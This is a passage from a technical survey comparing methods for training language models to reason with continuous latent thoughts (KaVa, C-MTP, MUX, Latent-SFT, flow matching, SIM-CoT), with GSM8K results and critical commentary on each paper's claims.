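*LoRi* (Solgi, Tian and Zhang, 2026) projects both traces onto the main directions in which the teacher's states vary, then matches their means and their matrices of average products between coordinates, without pairing individual states. Neither statistic depends on the order of the states, so swapping two latent steps would leave this part of the loss unchanged. *LoRi* also matches the state just before the answer, as CODI does.

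These methods use the same three base models, but the papers trained them under different conditions. The last row gives the range of scores for written reasoning in the three papers.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KaVa | 46.9% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| PMPS | 46.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% |
| LoRi | 50.0% | 54.9% | 70.0% |
| Written reasoning | 50.6–59.8% | 58.4–63.0% | 71.3–74.9% |

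For Llama 3.2 1B, KaVa's cache target contains about 393,000 numbers per problem. PMPS uses 32 categories for this model, so a 20-token solution has 640 shares. KaVa's target specifies what every attention head should be able to look up. PMPS's target doesn't distinguish between two numbers with the same shares, so the exact value has to come from the other losses. The two methods are nearly equally accurate, which suggests that most of the detail in the cache is unnecessary, at least when CODI's loss is also present.

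LoRi's results are harder to interpret. On an 8B Llama it scored 79.3%, above the 76.6% for written reasoning, after distillation on only 128 problems. According to the paper, the student starts from the base model, but the 1B student scores 58.1% when it writes its reasoning, compared with 34.8% for the base model. Distillation on so few problems could hardly produce that gain, so the student probably started from the teacher, which had been fine-tuned on all of GSM8K-Aug.

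### Is a good teacher state a good student state?

The teacher generates text, so its last layer prepares the next token, which the student will never write. Cheng and Van Durme found that this affects which hidden state can serve as the next input. Feeding back the state from layer 15 gave 15.1%, while layers 3 and 31 gave 8.7% and 9.2%, about the same as using no thoughts. They suggest that early layers mostly represent the current token and late layers the next one.

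Closely matching the teacher's hidden states can also fail to help the student. *OPMD* (2026) mapped a teacher's hidden states into a different student model and found that a small reconstruction error did not ensure that the student's remaining layers could use the mapped states. Sharing weights between teacher and student, as CODI, KaVa and PMPS do, should reduce this problem, but a small error can still matter if the next layer is sensitive to changes in that direction.

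The teacher has also seen text that the student can't predict. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes this for models that learn a teacher's token probabilities. If the teacher's prediction $q$ depends on extra context $R$, and the student sees only $z$, the student's best prediction is the average

$$p^\star(\cdot \mid z) = \mathbb{E}_{R\mid z}\big[q(\cdot \mid z, R)\big].$$

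An average of hidden states may not correspond to any line of reasoning, as Deng and colleagues found with 30+25 and 25+30, whereas an average of probabilities is still a usable prediction. In the egg problem, the question determines that 9 eggs are left, so the student can in principle compute that part of the teacher's state. It can't know the order or wording of the written solution, and training it to match the teacher's state exactly penalizes it for getting those wrong. Matching categories could penalize these differences less if both orders had similar shares, though the PMPS paper doesn't test this.

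Deng and colleagues got much better results by letting the student depart from its targets. After the emulator had learned to predict the teacher's states, the combined system scored 9.4% on GSM8K validation problems. Training only the student on the answers raised this to 13.0%, and training the emulator as well raised it to 21.9%. Before this last stage, the emulator's predictions resembled the teacher's written steps, but afterwards they were no longer readable. Cheng and Van Durme, however, found that accuracy fell when they let the answer loss change every layer of the network that generates the thoughts, and improved when they let it change only the layers after the one that supplies the next input.

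## Can a latent step be trained to equal a summary of the words it replaces?

A teacher's hidden states are difficult targets partly because they depend on details of wording that the student can't predict. A simpler target is a single vector computed from the embeddings of the words that a thought replaces, using a fixed rule such as averaging. This doesn't require running the teacher, because every written token already has an embedding.

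The first equation in the egg problem, 16-3-4=9, has seven tokens, and their average embedding is

$$\bar e = \tfrac17\big(e(16)+2e(-)+e(3)+e(4)+e(=)+e(9)\big).$$

The average does not depend on the order of the tokens. This is useful when a problem has two equivalent solutions, since 30+25=55 and 25+30=55 have the same target. But the false equation 9-3-4=16 also has the same average as the correct equation 16-3-4=9.

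### Predicting the average

*Think Silently, Think Fast* (2025) introduced CoLaR, which cuts the written solution into groups of $c$ consecutive tokens and replaces each group with one vector, the sum of the group's embeddings divided by $\sqrt c$. This scaling keeps the variance the same as that of a single embedding, because embeddings of different tokens are nearly uncorrelated. A plain average of four embeddings would have a quarter of that variance. Every training step uses a new random value of $c$, so one model can run at several compression ratios.

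As Yerram and colleagues describe it, a separate output network predicts a bell curve for the next vector, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. At test time, the model draws a vector from this curve and uses it as the next input. The usual loss for such a prediction is the negative log-probability of the correct vector $z$, which apart from a constant is

$$\sum_i \left[\frac{(z_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \log \sigma_i\right].$$

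If $\sigma$ were fixed, training would minimize the squared distance between the predicted mean and the target. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for missing the target but increases the second term.

CoLaR also trains the model's ordinary output layer on each group. That layer needs a single correct token as its label, so CoLaR picks one of the group's $c$ tokens at random. Over many picks, the best prediction gives each token in the group a probability of $1/c$. The next thought still comes from the bell curve, not from these probabilities.

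### Predicting the tokens inside the average

Yerram and colleagues' own method, C-MTP, uses averages as inputs but never trains the model to output one. It divides a solution with tokens $c_1,\dots,c_N$ into $r$ groups of $s$ tokens, and the thought for group $i$ is

$$z_i = \frac1s\sum_{j=1}^{s} e(c_{(i-1)s+j}).$$

With $s=2$, and counting the comma as a token, the egg solution becomes seven thoughts. The first averages "16" and "-", the second "3" and "-", the third "4" and "=", and the fourth "9" and the comma. In the second equation, the fifth thought averages "9" and "\*", the sixth averages "2" and "=", and the seventh is "18" by itself.

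The model learns to predict the tokens in each group. A small two-layer network turns the last hidden state into $s$ vectors, one for each position in the group, and the output matrix turns each vector into token probabilities. If $p_j$ is the prediction for position $j$, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sum_{j=1}^{s}\log p_j\big(c_{(i-1)s+j} \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_{i-1}\big),$$

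$$L_{\text{ans}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_t \mid x, z_1,\dots,z_r, y_{<t}).$$

The text determines every thought in advance, so the model can again be trained with teacher forcing and process the whole sequence in one pass. At test time, the model samples one token for each position in the group, averages their embeddings, and feeds the average back in. It stops reasoning when one of the sampled tokens is the end marker.

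Yerram and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K-Aug with Llama 3.2 1B, starting both from a model that could already write solutions.

| Tokens per thought | CoLaR | C-MTP | Average latent steps in C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.23% | 53.30% | 12.1 |
| 3 | 32.65% | 46.50% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 29.60% | 40.70% | 5.8 |

Written reasoning scored 61.94% with about 27 tokens. C-MTP beat CoLaR by at least 11 points at every group size and trained for about 5 epochs, compared with about 50 for CoLaR. The researchers found that whether they divided by $s$ or $\sqrt s$ had no effect, so that difference doesn't explain the gap. The main C-MTP runs also included CODI's distance loss, but the model still scored 52.12% without it, with two tokens per thought.

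CODI scored 53.03% with six latent steps. C-MTP needed twice as many steps to match it, and with about six steps it scored 12 points lower. C-MTP's main advantage over CODI is faster training. One training step took 343 milliseconds, compared with 822 for CODI, although the gap narrowed with larger batches. Given the same short training time, C-MTP with four tokens per thought trained on 175,000 problems and scored 33.59%, while CODI trained on 88,000 and scored 26.00%. With the full dataset and longer training, CODI scored well above that version of C-MTP.

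### When the sampled tokens are wrong

The model predicts each position in a group separately, which can cause errors when a problem has two good first steps. Suppose the egg solution could start with "16-" or "3+", and the model gives each a probability of one half. If it samples the two positions independently, half of its samples will be "16+" or "3-", which mix the two solutions.

A wrong token also becomes part of the next input. Yerram and colleagues show this on the egg problem, using a C-MTP model trained on solutions written in sentences. The model correctly computed 16-3=13, but then multiplied 13 by 4 to get 52, subtracted 16 to get 36, and gave 72 dollars as the answer. It had always received correct earlier thoughts during training, so it was not trained to recover from such mistakes. Longer solutions in ordinary language give these errors more chances to accumulate.

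Some errors may come from averaging. In one case the model produced 12/21=1, and the researchers explain that averaging made the two numbers identical, so the model divided a number by itself. This explanation requires each digit to be a separate token, but Llama usually stores a two-digit number as one token.

### New problem structures

GSM8K-Aug is repetitive. Yerram and colleagues replaced the numbers in its solutions with letters and found that 100 patterns, such as one multiplication followed by another, cover 53% of the problems. For their test on two-, three- and four-step problems, they left half of the patterns out of training, then repeated each run with the halves swapped. The table averages the two results. C-MTP used four tokens per thought, and CODI had a similar number of latent steps.

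| Steps in the solution | C-MTP, familiar patterns | C-MTP, new patterns | CODI, familiar patterns | CODI, new patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.9% | 57.0% | 75.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 44.5% | 41.1% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.0% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 15.5% |

CODI beat C-MTP in one of the two comparisons on two-step problems, by 63.79% to 60.40%, although the researchers write that C-MTP generalizes better in all settings. C-MTP was clearly ahead on longer problems with new patterns, but it was also far ahead on those with familiar patterns, so the results don't show that CODI overfits to patterns, which the researchers suggest it does. On four-step problems, CODI's accuracy fell only 2.7 points when the patterns were new, while C-MTP's fell 8.6. CODI may have had too little training data, because in another experiment C-MTP did better than CODI with up to about 100,000 training problems.

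### The case against averages

Chen and colleagues tested averages in a different way and concluded that they make poor targets. They took staged replacement with GPT-2, where each thought is the last layer's hidden state, and added the penalty

$$\lVert z_k - \bar e_k \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\bar e_k$ is the average embedding of the whole step that thought $k$ replaced. The best accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.2%. The penalized thoughts also held less of the written reasoning. When the researchers trained a small transformer to reconstruct the steps from frozen thoughts, its loss was 1.097 with the penalty and 0.722 without it. Even thoughts trained only on the answer did better, at 0.824.

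Chen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that averaging loses information. To test this, they trained a model to answer from the question and the true averages, so it didn't have to predict them. It reached 41.23%, while a model that wrote its own reasoning reached 43.1%.

That small gap understates the problem because the averages came from correct solutions and included the last step. In the egg problem, the model received a vector that contained the embedding of "18". A model that could read "9\*2=18" would only have to copy the last number. GPT-2 had the answer mixed into its input and still got most problems wrong, so it evidently couldn't extract the result reliably.

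The missing order is less clearly to blame. It should usually still be possible to identify the tokens from an average of a few 768-dimensional embeddings, and in a short equation the tokens are often enough to tell which number is the result. GPT-2 may not have learned to separate the tokens in the average.

Their second reason is that Euclidean distance gives poor control over the thought. The same distance can correspond to a harmless error or to one that changes the answer, depending on its direction. The egg problem shows how weak the penalty can be. If a thought equals the average for 16-3-4=8 instead of 16-3-4=9, six of the seven embeddings are correct, and the error is only

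$$\tfrac17\big(e(8)-e(9)\big).$$

The squared distance is therefore 1/49 of the squared distance between the two embeddings. With C-MTP's loss, the other tokens don't reduce the penalty for the mistake, because the loss for "9" depends only on the probability the model gives that token.

Predicting tokens also handles uncertainty better than minimizing squared error, which favors a blend when two different steps are possible. C-MTP can give both sets of tokens a high probability and then sample, so the next input is always an exact average of real tokens, though the sampled tokens may not belong together.

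C-MTP's success therefore doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' result. C-MTP also used a larger model and averaged two to four tokens instead of a whole step. Comparing C-MTP with CoLaR gives better evidence that the form of the prediction matters, because both used the same base model and group sizes, and nearly the same averages. Group size also matters, since C-MTP lost 12.6 points when it went from two tokens per thought to four.

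### Weights that preserve the order

A weighted average can preserve token order, which a plain average loses. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) uses as its target a probability distribution over the vocabulary that gives earlier tokens in a step more weight than later ones. In the version that worked best on GSM8K, the weight of the token at position $j$ is proportional to $0.9^{\,j-1}$.

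For 16-3-4=9, the target is 19.2% for "16", 31.2% for the two minus signs together, 15.5% for "3", 12.6% for "4", 11.3% for "=" and 10.2% for "9". For the false equation 9-3-4=16, the shares of "9" and "16" would be swapped. If $m$ is the target and $x$ is the thought, the loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(m \,\Vert\, \mathrm{softmax}(Wx/\tau)\big),$$

where $W$ is the model's output matrix and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how concentrated the probabilities are. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The method also uses the answer loss and, in its main version, a loss like CODI's just before the answer.

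A token can occur more than once in a step, so the order is recoverable only if no two sets of positions have the same total weight. Suleymanzade and colleagues prove that this holds for 0.9. If two sets had equal totals, 0.9 would be a root of a polynomial whose coefficients are all -1, 0 or 1, but the only nonzero rational roots such a polynomial can have are 1 and -1. The proof applies to the target, which the model only approximates. Swapping the last two tokens of the egg equation changes their shares by about one percentage point, so the prediction has to be quite accurate to preserve their order.

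With Llama 3.2 1B, these weights gave 57.2% on GSM8K and equal weights gave 54.2%, so preserving order seems to help only a little. The researchers suggest that short equations are so regular that the model can often recover the order from the tokens alone.

The targets had a much larger effect. As the number of latent steps with a target rose from zero to six, accuracy rose from 32.7% to 48.2%. These runs apparently didn't use CODI's loss. The score with no targets is close to the 33.8% that Chen and colleagues got by training the same model with the answer-only loss. The main version of MUX averaged 56.7% over three runs, about one point above Shen and colleagues' figure for CODI. On GPT-2, MUX reached 48.1%, four points above written reasoning.

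MUX's thoughts are also much easier to read than CODI's. The five most probable tokens at each thought contained 68.6% of the tokens in the matching step, compared with 12.5% for CODI. The researchers prove that, because different steps have different targets, the thoughts cannot all be nearly identical if this loss is low enough.

In a search problem, a thought may need to hold a set of candidates whose order doesn't matter, so equal weights are appropriate. One of the paper's tasks is to put a plus or minus sign before each number in a list so that the total is as small as possible without being negative. The target for a thought can give equal probability to every partial sum reachable so far. MUX solved 99.6% of these problems, compared with 84.6% for written reasoning. For most word problems, though, the training data contain only one solution, so they don't supply such a set.

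### Giving the result most of the weight

*RuPLaR* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses one thought per step, but sets each token's share of the target by its role in the equation. The result gets $1-\lambda$, and the numbers and operators before the equals sign split the remaining $\lambda$ equally. With the best setting, $\lambda=0.2$, the target for 16-3-4=9 gives 80% to "9" and 5% each to "16", "-", "3" and "4".

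The model learns to predict these shares, and its next input is the average of the vocabulary's embeddings, weighted by those predictions. Another loss keeps each thought's hidden state similar to the question's. With Llama 3.2 1B and about three latent steps per problem, RuPLaR scored 46.0% on GSM8K. Accuracy fell to 41.0% with $\lambda=0.3$ and to 39.3% with $\lambda=0.7$. In a related version that adds random noise to the target, giving every token equal importance instead of applying the rule lowered accuracy from 45.0% to 35.1%.

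At $\lambda=0.2$, the target for the egg problem's first thought is mostly the embedding of "9", and the target for the second is mostly the embedding of "18". This is close to writing out only the result of each step, so a useful comparison would be a model that writes only those results in ordinary tokens.

Luo and colleagues also tried groups of two tokens with equal weights, as in CoLaR. Their method averaged 52.3% over four arithmetic tests, and CoLaR averaged 48.8%. In Yerram and colleagues' results on the same tests, also with two tokens per thought, C-MTP averaged 55.8% and CoLaR averaged 48.3%.

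### How close the thoughts stay to the vocabulary

A target computed from embeddings fixes the coordinates that the answer-only loss leaves open, but it also limits what a thought can be. In C-MTP, every thought is an average of $s$ token embeddings. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so with two per thought there are about 8 billion possible thoughts, each corresponding to a pair of written tokens. The model can't feed back an intermediate result that has no token. Averaging discards the tokens' order, but some information about it may survive because later positions can attend to the internal states from which the model predicted the tokens in order.

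MUX restricts the thought less because it feeds back the hidden state itself and uses the vocabulary only to compute the loss. For tokens outside the step, the KL divergence depends only on their total probability. The thought can therefore store other information in how it divides that small probability among them.

This difference may explain why equal weights lowered RuPLaR's score by about 10 points and MUX's by only 3. In RuPLaR, the weighted average is the next input, so a result with a small weight has little influence on what later steps receive. MUX's best rule gives the result the smallest weight in the step, and a rule that gave later tokens more weight did slightly worse, at 55.2%. MUX's hidden state could presumably still carry the result clearly enough for the next step to use.

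## Can the targets be learned first, by compressing written reasoning?

Averaging word embeddings compresses written reasoning by a fixed rule, whereas with a learned encoder, training determines what the vectors keep. In the first stage, the encoder turns the written solution into a few vectors, and a decoder is trained to recover the solution or the answer from them. In the second stage, a generator that is given only the question learns to produce the encoder's vectors.

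### What the encoder knows and the generator does not

The scheme resembles a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a standard method for learning compressed representations. It also offers a way around the integral over all possible thoughts. Thoughts drawn at random from the question alone rarely lead to the answer, but an encoder that has read the written solution $C$ can propose useful ones. For any such encoder $q$,

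$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{L\sim q(L\mid x,C)}\big[\log p(y \mid L,x)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(L\mid x,C)\,\Vert\,p(L\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is high if the answer follows from the encoder's thoughts. The second penalizes thoughts the generator, $p(L \mid x)$, is unlikely to produce.

At test time there is no solution to encode, so only the generator is used. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025), which applies this approach to written reasoning, notes that a better encoder doesn't guarantee a better generator. The penalty discourages the encoder from producing thoughts that are improbable under the generator, but the encoder can still leave out many that are probable under it.

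The encoder can also put the answer into the thoughts. In the egg problem, a single vector that means "18" would let the decoder answer perfectly, but the generator would have to solve the whole problem without intermediate steps to produce that vector from the question. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) calls this answer leakage and adds a KL divergence in the opposite direction to keep the encoder to thoughts the generator can produce. *ReGuLaR* (2026) instead gives its encoder only the question and the earlier thoughts, and uses the written reasoning as the text to recover.

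### Latent-SFT

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, divide the written solution into segments of, for example, two or four tokens and insert a placeholder after each one. The encoder starts as a copy of the base model and computes a hidden state $h_i$ at placeholder $i$. An attention mask lets the placeholder see only the reasoning before it, so an early thought can't contain a later result. The thought is then an average of the vocabulary's embeddings, with weights that come from the hidden state:

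$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_i/\tau), \qquad z_i = \sum_v \alpha_{i,v}\, e(v).$$

The researchers restrict thoughts this way because a pretrained model's first layer has only received token embeddings, and last-layer hidden states are distributed very differently.

To train the encoder, they give the model the question and the thoughts so far and have it write the rest of the solution and the answer. A second mask hides the steps that the thoughts replace. With four tokens per segment, the second thought in the egg problem comes after "16-3-4=9,", and the model must continue with "9\*2=18". The model could still work out the 9 from the question, so this loss favors thoughts that hold the 9 but doesn't guarantee that they do.

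The generator then learns to predict the weights $\alpha_i$ with a KL loss, alongside the usual loss on the answer. To keep the generator from memorizing the encoder's quirks, the researchers add fresh Gumbel noise to $\log \alpha_i$ at every training step and apply the softmax again. This also flattens the targets on average. If a target gives two tokens 90% and 10%, the noisy versions average about 82% and 18%, and the expected gradient is the same as if the generator were trained on that average. Some of the benefit may therefore come simply from smoothing the targets.

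The table gives results on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens or latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 49.4% | 70.1 |
| CoLaR, two tokens per thought | 40.1% | 12.7 |
| Latent-SFT, two tokens per thought | 52.4% | 12.8 |
| The same, without noise | 50.4% | 12.4 |
| The same, with hidden states as thoughts | 41.1% | 12.8 |
| The same, without the encoder's mask | 41.3% | 12.9 |
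| Latent-SFT, four tokens per thought | 46.8% | 6.8 |

Deng, Pang and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning can beat written reasoning, but their baseline is weak. Other papers report 58% to 63% for written reasoning with this model when the solutions are equations. Also, replacing every two tokens with one thought can't shorten 70 tokens to 13, so the baseline apparently used longer solutions or counted tokens differently.

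C-MTP, which feeds back plain averages, did about as well with two tokens per thought but six points worse with four. Although the training conditions differed, this suggests that a learned encoder helps mainly when each thought replaces more text.

On harder mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Latent-SFT scored 79.8% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, compared with 73.8% for written reasoning. On the 2024 AIME competition, Latent-SFT scored 19.2% and written reasoning 17.7%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The researchers limited reasoning to about 4,000 tokens. Written solutions on AIME averaged 4,016 tokens, so the limit must have cut off most of them, while the latent chains averaged 1,484 steps. Latent-SFT therefore had an advantage under a tight length limit, but written reasoning might do better with a higher limit.

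### When a question has several solutions

Latent-SFT compresses one solution per question, but many questions have several. In *Limits of Continuous Chain-of-Thought in Multi-Step and Multi-Chain Reasoning*, Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka (2026) tested whether older methods benefit from training on more than one. They had GPT-4.1 write two to five different solutions for each of 100,000 GSM8K-style questions and kept the solutions with correct answers. In each epoch, the model trained on one solution per question, which was either the same every time or chosen at random.

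| Model and training | One solution | Several solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, written reasoning | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 18.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 24.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2, written reasoning | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-2, Coconut | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 15.6% | 14.8% |

Written reasoning gained about four points with both models, while Coconut and CODI gained nothing. Suleymanzade, Bergmeister and Jegelka suggest that CODI's student has to match a different teacher state each time it sees the same question, so it learns the average of those states. This averaging should matter less for arithmetic than for multiplying three matrices, $ABC$, where one solution computes $AB$ first and the other computes $BC$ first. Training on both orders lowered CODI's accuracy from 23.5% to 18.9%, though written reasoning also fell, from 97.2% to 95.6%. Coconut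 has no teacher states to average, but its single sequence of thoughts still has to work for whichever solution the loss scores next.

### Carrying noise to a target

A generator that produces different thoughts on different runs can keep the solutions separate. Flow matching trains such a generator by having it move a random vector toward a target in small steps. Let $\bar z$ be the target and $\epsilon$ a random vector of the same size, drawn from a standard bell curve. The straight line between them is

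$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,\bar z,$$

which is pure noise at $t=0$ and the target at $t=1$. The velocity along this line is always $\bar z-\epsilon$. The model sees only the question $x$, the time $t$ and the point $z_t$, and learns to predict the velocity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \big\lVert v(z_t,t,x) - (\bar z-\epsilon)\big\rVert^2 .$$

To generate a thought in $S$ steps, we start with new noise and repeatedly add $v/S$.

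Suppose a thought is a single number and the question has two equally common solutions, encoded as -1 and +1. A model that predicts the thought directly with squared error learns to output 0, which is neither solution. Flow matching also uses squared error, but it moves a point from random noise to a solution in steps, and its prediction depends on where the point is. At the start, the noise gives no information about the target, so the best guess of the target is 0. Halfway along, a point at 0.5 has an 88% chance of being on its way to +1, so the best guess is 0.76. If the noise was 1, an ideal model ends at 0 after one step, at 0.76 after two steps and almost exactly at 1 after four. If the noise was -1, it ends near -1 after four steps. With enough steps, each run reaches one of the solutions.

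Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this to reasoning in *LaDiR*. Their VAE encodes each sentence of a solution as a block of vectors, and the generator produces one block after another. The researchers remove the text after "The answer is" before encoding, but the last sentence may still contain the result. In a second stage, the generator trains on its own earlier blocks instead of the encoder's, which exposes it to its own errors.

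### Which vectors can a model generate?

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) encodes the whole solution at once, as eight vectors of 512 numbers. The generator, a Llama 3.2 1B model, refines all eight together in 20 steps and then writes the answer from them. The paper also decodes the generated vectors into written equations and checks the answer there.

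Their experiments show that a more exact encoder can give worse targets.

| Encoder | Solutions reconstructed exactly | Accuracy of the model's answer | Accuracy of the decoded thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 vectors | 96.8% | 47.1% | 53.2% |
| 16 vectors | 98.6% | 39.7% | 45.3% |
| 32 vectors | 99.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% |
| 8 vectors, no corruption in training | 99.8% | 43.8% | 49.4% |

Across 66 encoders, the correlation between reconstruction and the accuracy of the decoded thought was -0.12. The encoder's loss rewards preserving every detail, which the generator must then produce from the question. Corrupting the encoder's input and its vectors during training made reconstruction slightly worse but improved accuracy. Ouali and colleagues explain that each solution then occupies a region instead of a precise point, so the generator can be slightly off and still produce a thought that decodes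 correctly. Encoding equations instead of sentences also raised accuracy, from 40.9% to 48.6%.

The decoded thought was right more often than the model's own answer, so the thoughts sometimes contained a correct answer that the model failed to use. This happened partly because the model had learned to answer from the encoder's exact vectors, which it never receives at test time. When half of its training inputs were its own imperfect predictions, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.3%.

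Adding several solutions per question to the generator's training data also raised accuracy, from 51.9% to 54.0%. Adding new questions of the same kind instead gave 51.7%, so the gain doesn't seem to come just from having more data.

In the final stage of training, the model generates eight thoughts for each new question, and those that decode to the right answer become new targets. This filter checks only the answer, so a thought with faulty steps can pass. The model also trains on the answer loss, with gradients running back through ten generation steps. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 59.1% with the answer loss, but was 55.1% without it. Training on the answer alone had failed to teach GPT-2 to use latent steps, but here the answer loss improved thoughts that already had targets.

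In the paper's comparison on the same 1B model, *LaDiR* scored 40.6%, KaVa 56.5% and written reasoning 62.5%. The final model's lead over KaVa depends on extra data, including about 216,000 additional solutions and 100,000 new questions with answers. Before the final stage, the model scored slightly below KaVa, even with the additional solutions. Ouali and colleagues report that with two generation steps, the model reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in about a quarter of the time, although their main results give 95%.

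When the final model was given five times as much computation for its thoughts, the accuracy of the decoded thoughts rose by 24.2 points, but the accuracy of the model's own answers rose by only 1.8 points. The model can evidently answer many questions from a thought that is still too rough to decode.

### Training on a distribution of solutions

*Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching without a learned encoder. For each question, the method samples ten written solutions from a teacher, keeps the correct ones, and turns each into six vectors by taking weighted averages of the solution's embeddings. The flow learns to generate all six vectors from the question, and a frozen language model writes the answer from them. The answer loss and a loss like MUX's also train the flow.

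They also create targets by blending two solutions to the same question, $\lambda z^{(j)} + (1-\lambda)z^{(k)}$ with a random $\lambda$, and use these alongside the originals. This improved the results, even though it seems to undo the advantage of keeping solutions separate. To check that blends are usable, the researchers averaged the embeddings of two correct solutions with matching lengths, and a model that read the average still answered correctly 99.99% of the time. But if both solutions end with the answer, as they usually do in this dataset, averaging leaves the answer unchanged and the model only has to copy it.

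Kim and colleagues mainly measured how often at least one of 512 attempts was correct. All the models in the table are GPT-2.

| Training | GSM8K, one attempt | GSM8K, 512 attempts | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 37.9% | 76.3% | 2.5% | 30.7% |
| MUX | 43.4% | 78.3% | 2.2% | 38.0% |
| Rationale distribution distillation | 40.5% | 78.6% | 1.5% | 43.4% |
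| Written reasoning | 47.5% | 89.5% | 2.8% | 43.5% |

On MATH-500, the method nearly matched written reasoning when each was given 512 attempts per problem, but it had the lowest accuracy when given one. Many of these problems have short numerical answers, so a model that spreads its guesses more widely can do better over 512 attempts without reasoning better.

Much of the improvement came from the additional solutions. When Kim and colleagues gave them to CODI, its success rate over 512 attempts rose from 28.4% to 37.0% on three advanced mathematics tests, compared with 39.8% for their own method. On three arithmetic tests the rate stayed at about 52%, which agrees with the earlier finding that CODI doesn't benefit from several solutions. CODI's accuracy with one attempt fell slightly on both groups of tests.

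The researchers also tested how much sampling different thoughts helps. They drew one thought per question from their trained model and reused it for all 512 attempts, so that only the answer tokens varied. The success rate fell from 54.7% to 54.0% on arithmetic and from 39.8% to 38.5% on advanced mathematics. Almost all of the benefit of repeated attempts therefore came from sampling different answers from the same thought.

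## What does requiring each thought to be decodable into text do to it?

A decodability loss trains the thoughts without target vectors. The model produces thoughts from the question, a second network predicts the matching reasoning step from each thought, and training changes the thoughts to make that step easier to predict. An encoder works in the other direction, turning each written solution into vectors that a generator then has to reproduce.

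### Writing each step from one thought

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, add a decoder of this kind to existing methods. It has the same architecture as the language model. To write step $k$, it receives the thought $z_k$ as its first input vector and then the tokens of the step, but never the question or the other thoughts. If $S_k$ is the written step and $q(S_k\mid z_k)$ is the product of the probabilities that the decoder gives to its tokens, the loss is

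$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\sum_{k}\log q(S_k\mid z_k).$$

The full objective is a weighted sum of this loss and the answer loss. The gradient runs back through the decoder into $z_k$, and from there into the language model and the earlier thoughts. After training, the researchers discard the decoder, so the method adds no overhead at inference.

For the egg problem, the loss has one term per equation:

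$$-\log q(\text{16-3-4=9}\mid z_1) \;-\; \log q(\text{9*2=18}\mid z_2).$$

Teacher forcing affects what the thoughts have to contain. When the decoder predicts the "9" that ends the first equation, it already has "16-3-4=" as input and may be able to do the subtraction itself. So $z_1$ needs the numbers and operations but not necessarily the result. But the decoder can get the "9" that begins the second equation only from $z_2$, so the model must have worked it out by its second thought. Neither term requires a thought to contain 18.

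Hiding the question from the decoder matters because a decoder that could see it might solve the step without using the thought. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) applies the idea to questions about images and hides both the question and the image. In one version of its loss, the decoder decodes a randomly chosen step of each training example from the matching thought, and in another it decodes the whole solution from all the thoughts.

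A trained decoder can also show what the thoughts contain. For a problem about harvesting 120 watermelons, Wei and colleagues' decoder produced 0.3\*120=36, 120-36=84, 3/4\*84=63 and 84-63=21 from four successive thoughts. Any thoughts after the last step repeated the final result.

### Accuracy with and without the decoder

Wei and colleagues added the decoder to Coconut and CODI and trained on GSM8K-Aug. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

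| Model and method | Without decoder | With decoder | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Coconut | 36.6% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2, CODI | 42.0% | 42.6% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Coconut | 33.2% | 42.2% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CODI | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, CODI | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CODI | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% |

The decoder added 8.2 and 9.0 points to Coconut but only 0.6 to 3.4 points to CODI. CODI already trains the same weights to write the solutions, which may leave less for the decoder to add. Some of CODI's gain on the 1B model may also come from a weak baseline, since Shen and colleagues reported a higher CODI score of 55.6% on that model. On three other arithmetic tests, the decoder raised Coconut's average by 4.3 points with GPT-2 and 9.0 with Llama, and CODI's by at most 1.0 point. The SIM-CoT researchers write that their method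 closes the gap to written reasoning on larger models, but the 8B model was still 7.6 points behind.

With the decoder, training remained stable at numbers of latent steps where plain Coconut could collapse. Larger decoders made the results worse. For CODI on Llama 1B, accuracy was 56.1% with a 1B decoder, 50.4% with a 3B decoder and 50.0% with an 8B decoder, compared with 52.7% without any decoder. Wei and colleagues suggest that a decoder copied from the same model represents information in a compatible way, while a larger one first has to be aligned with the model. A stronger decoder may also be able to write a step from a less informative thought, but that would only shrink the benefit and would not explain why accuracy fell below the result without a decoder.

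### What the loss guarantees

The mutual information between a thought $Z$ and a written step $S$ is the amount by which knowing the thought reduces uncertainty about the step:

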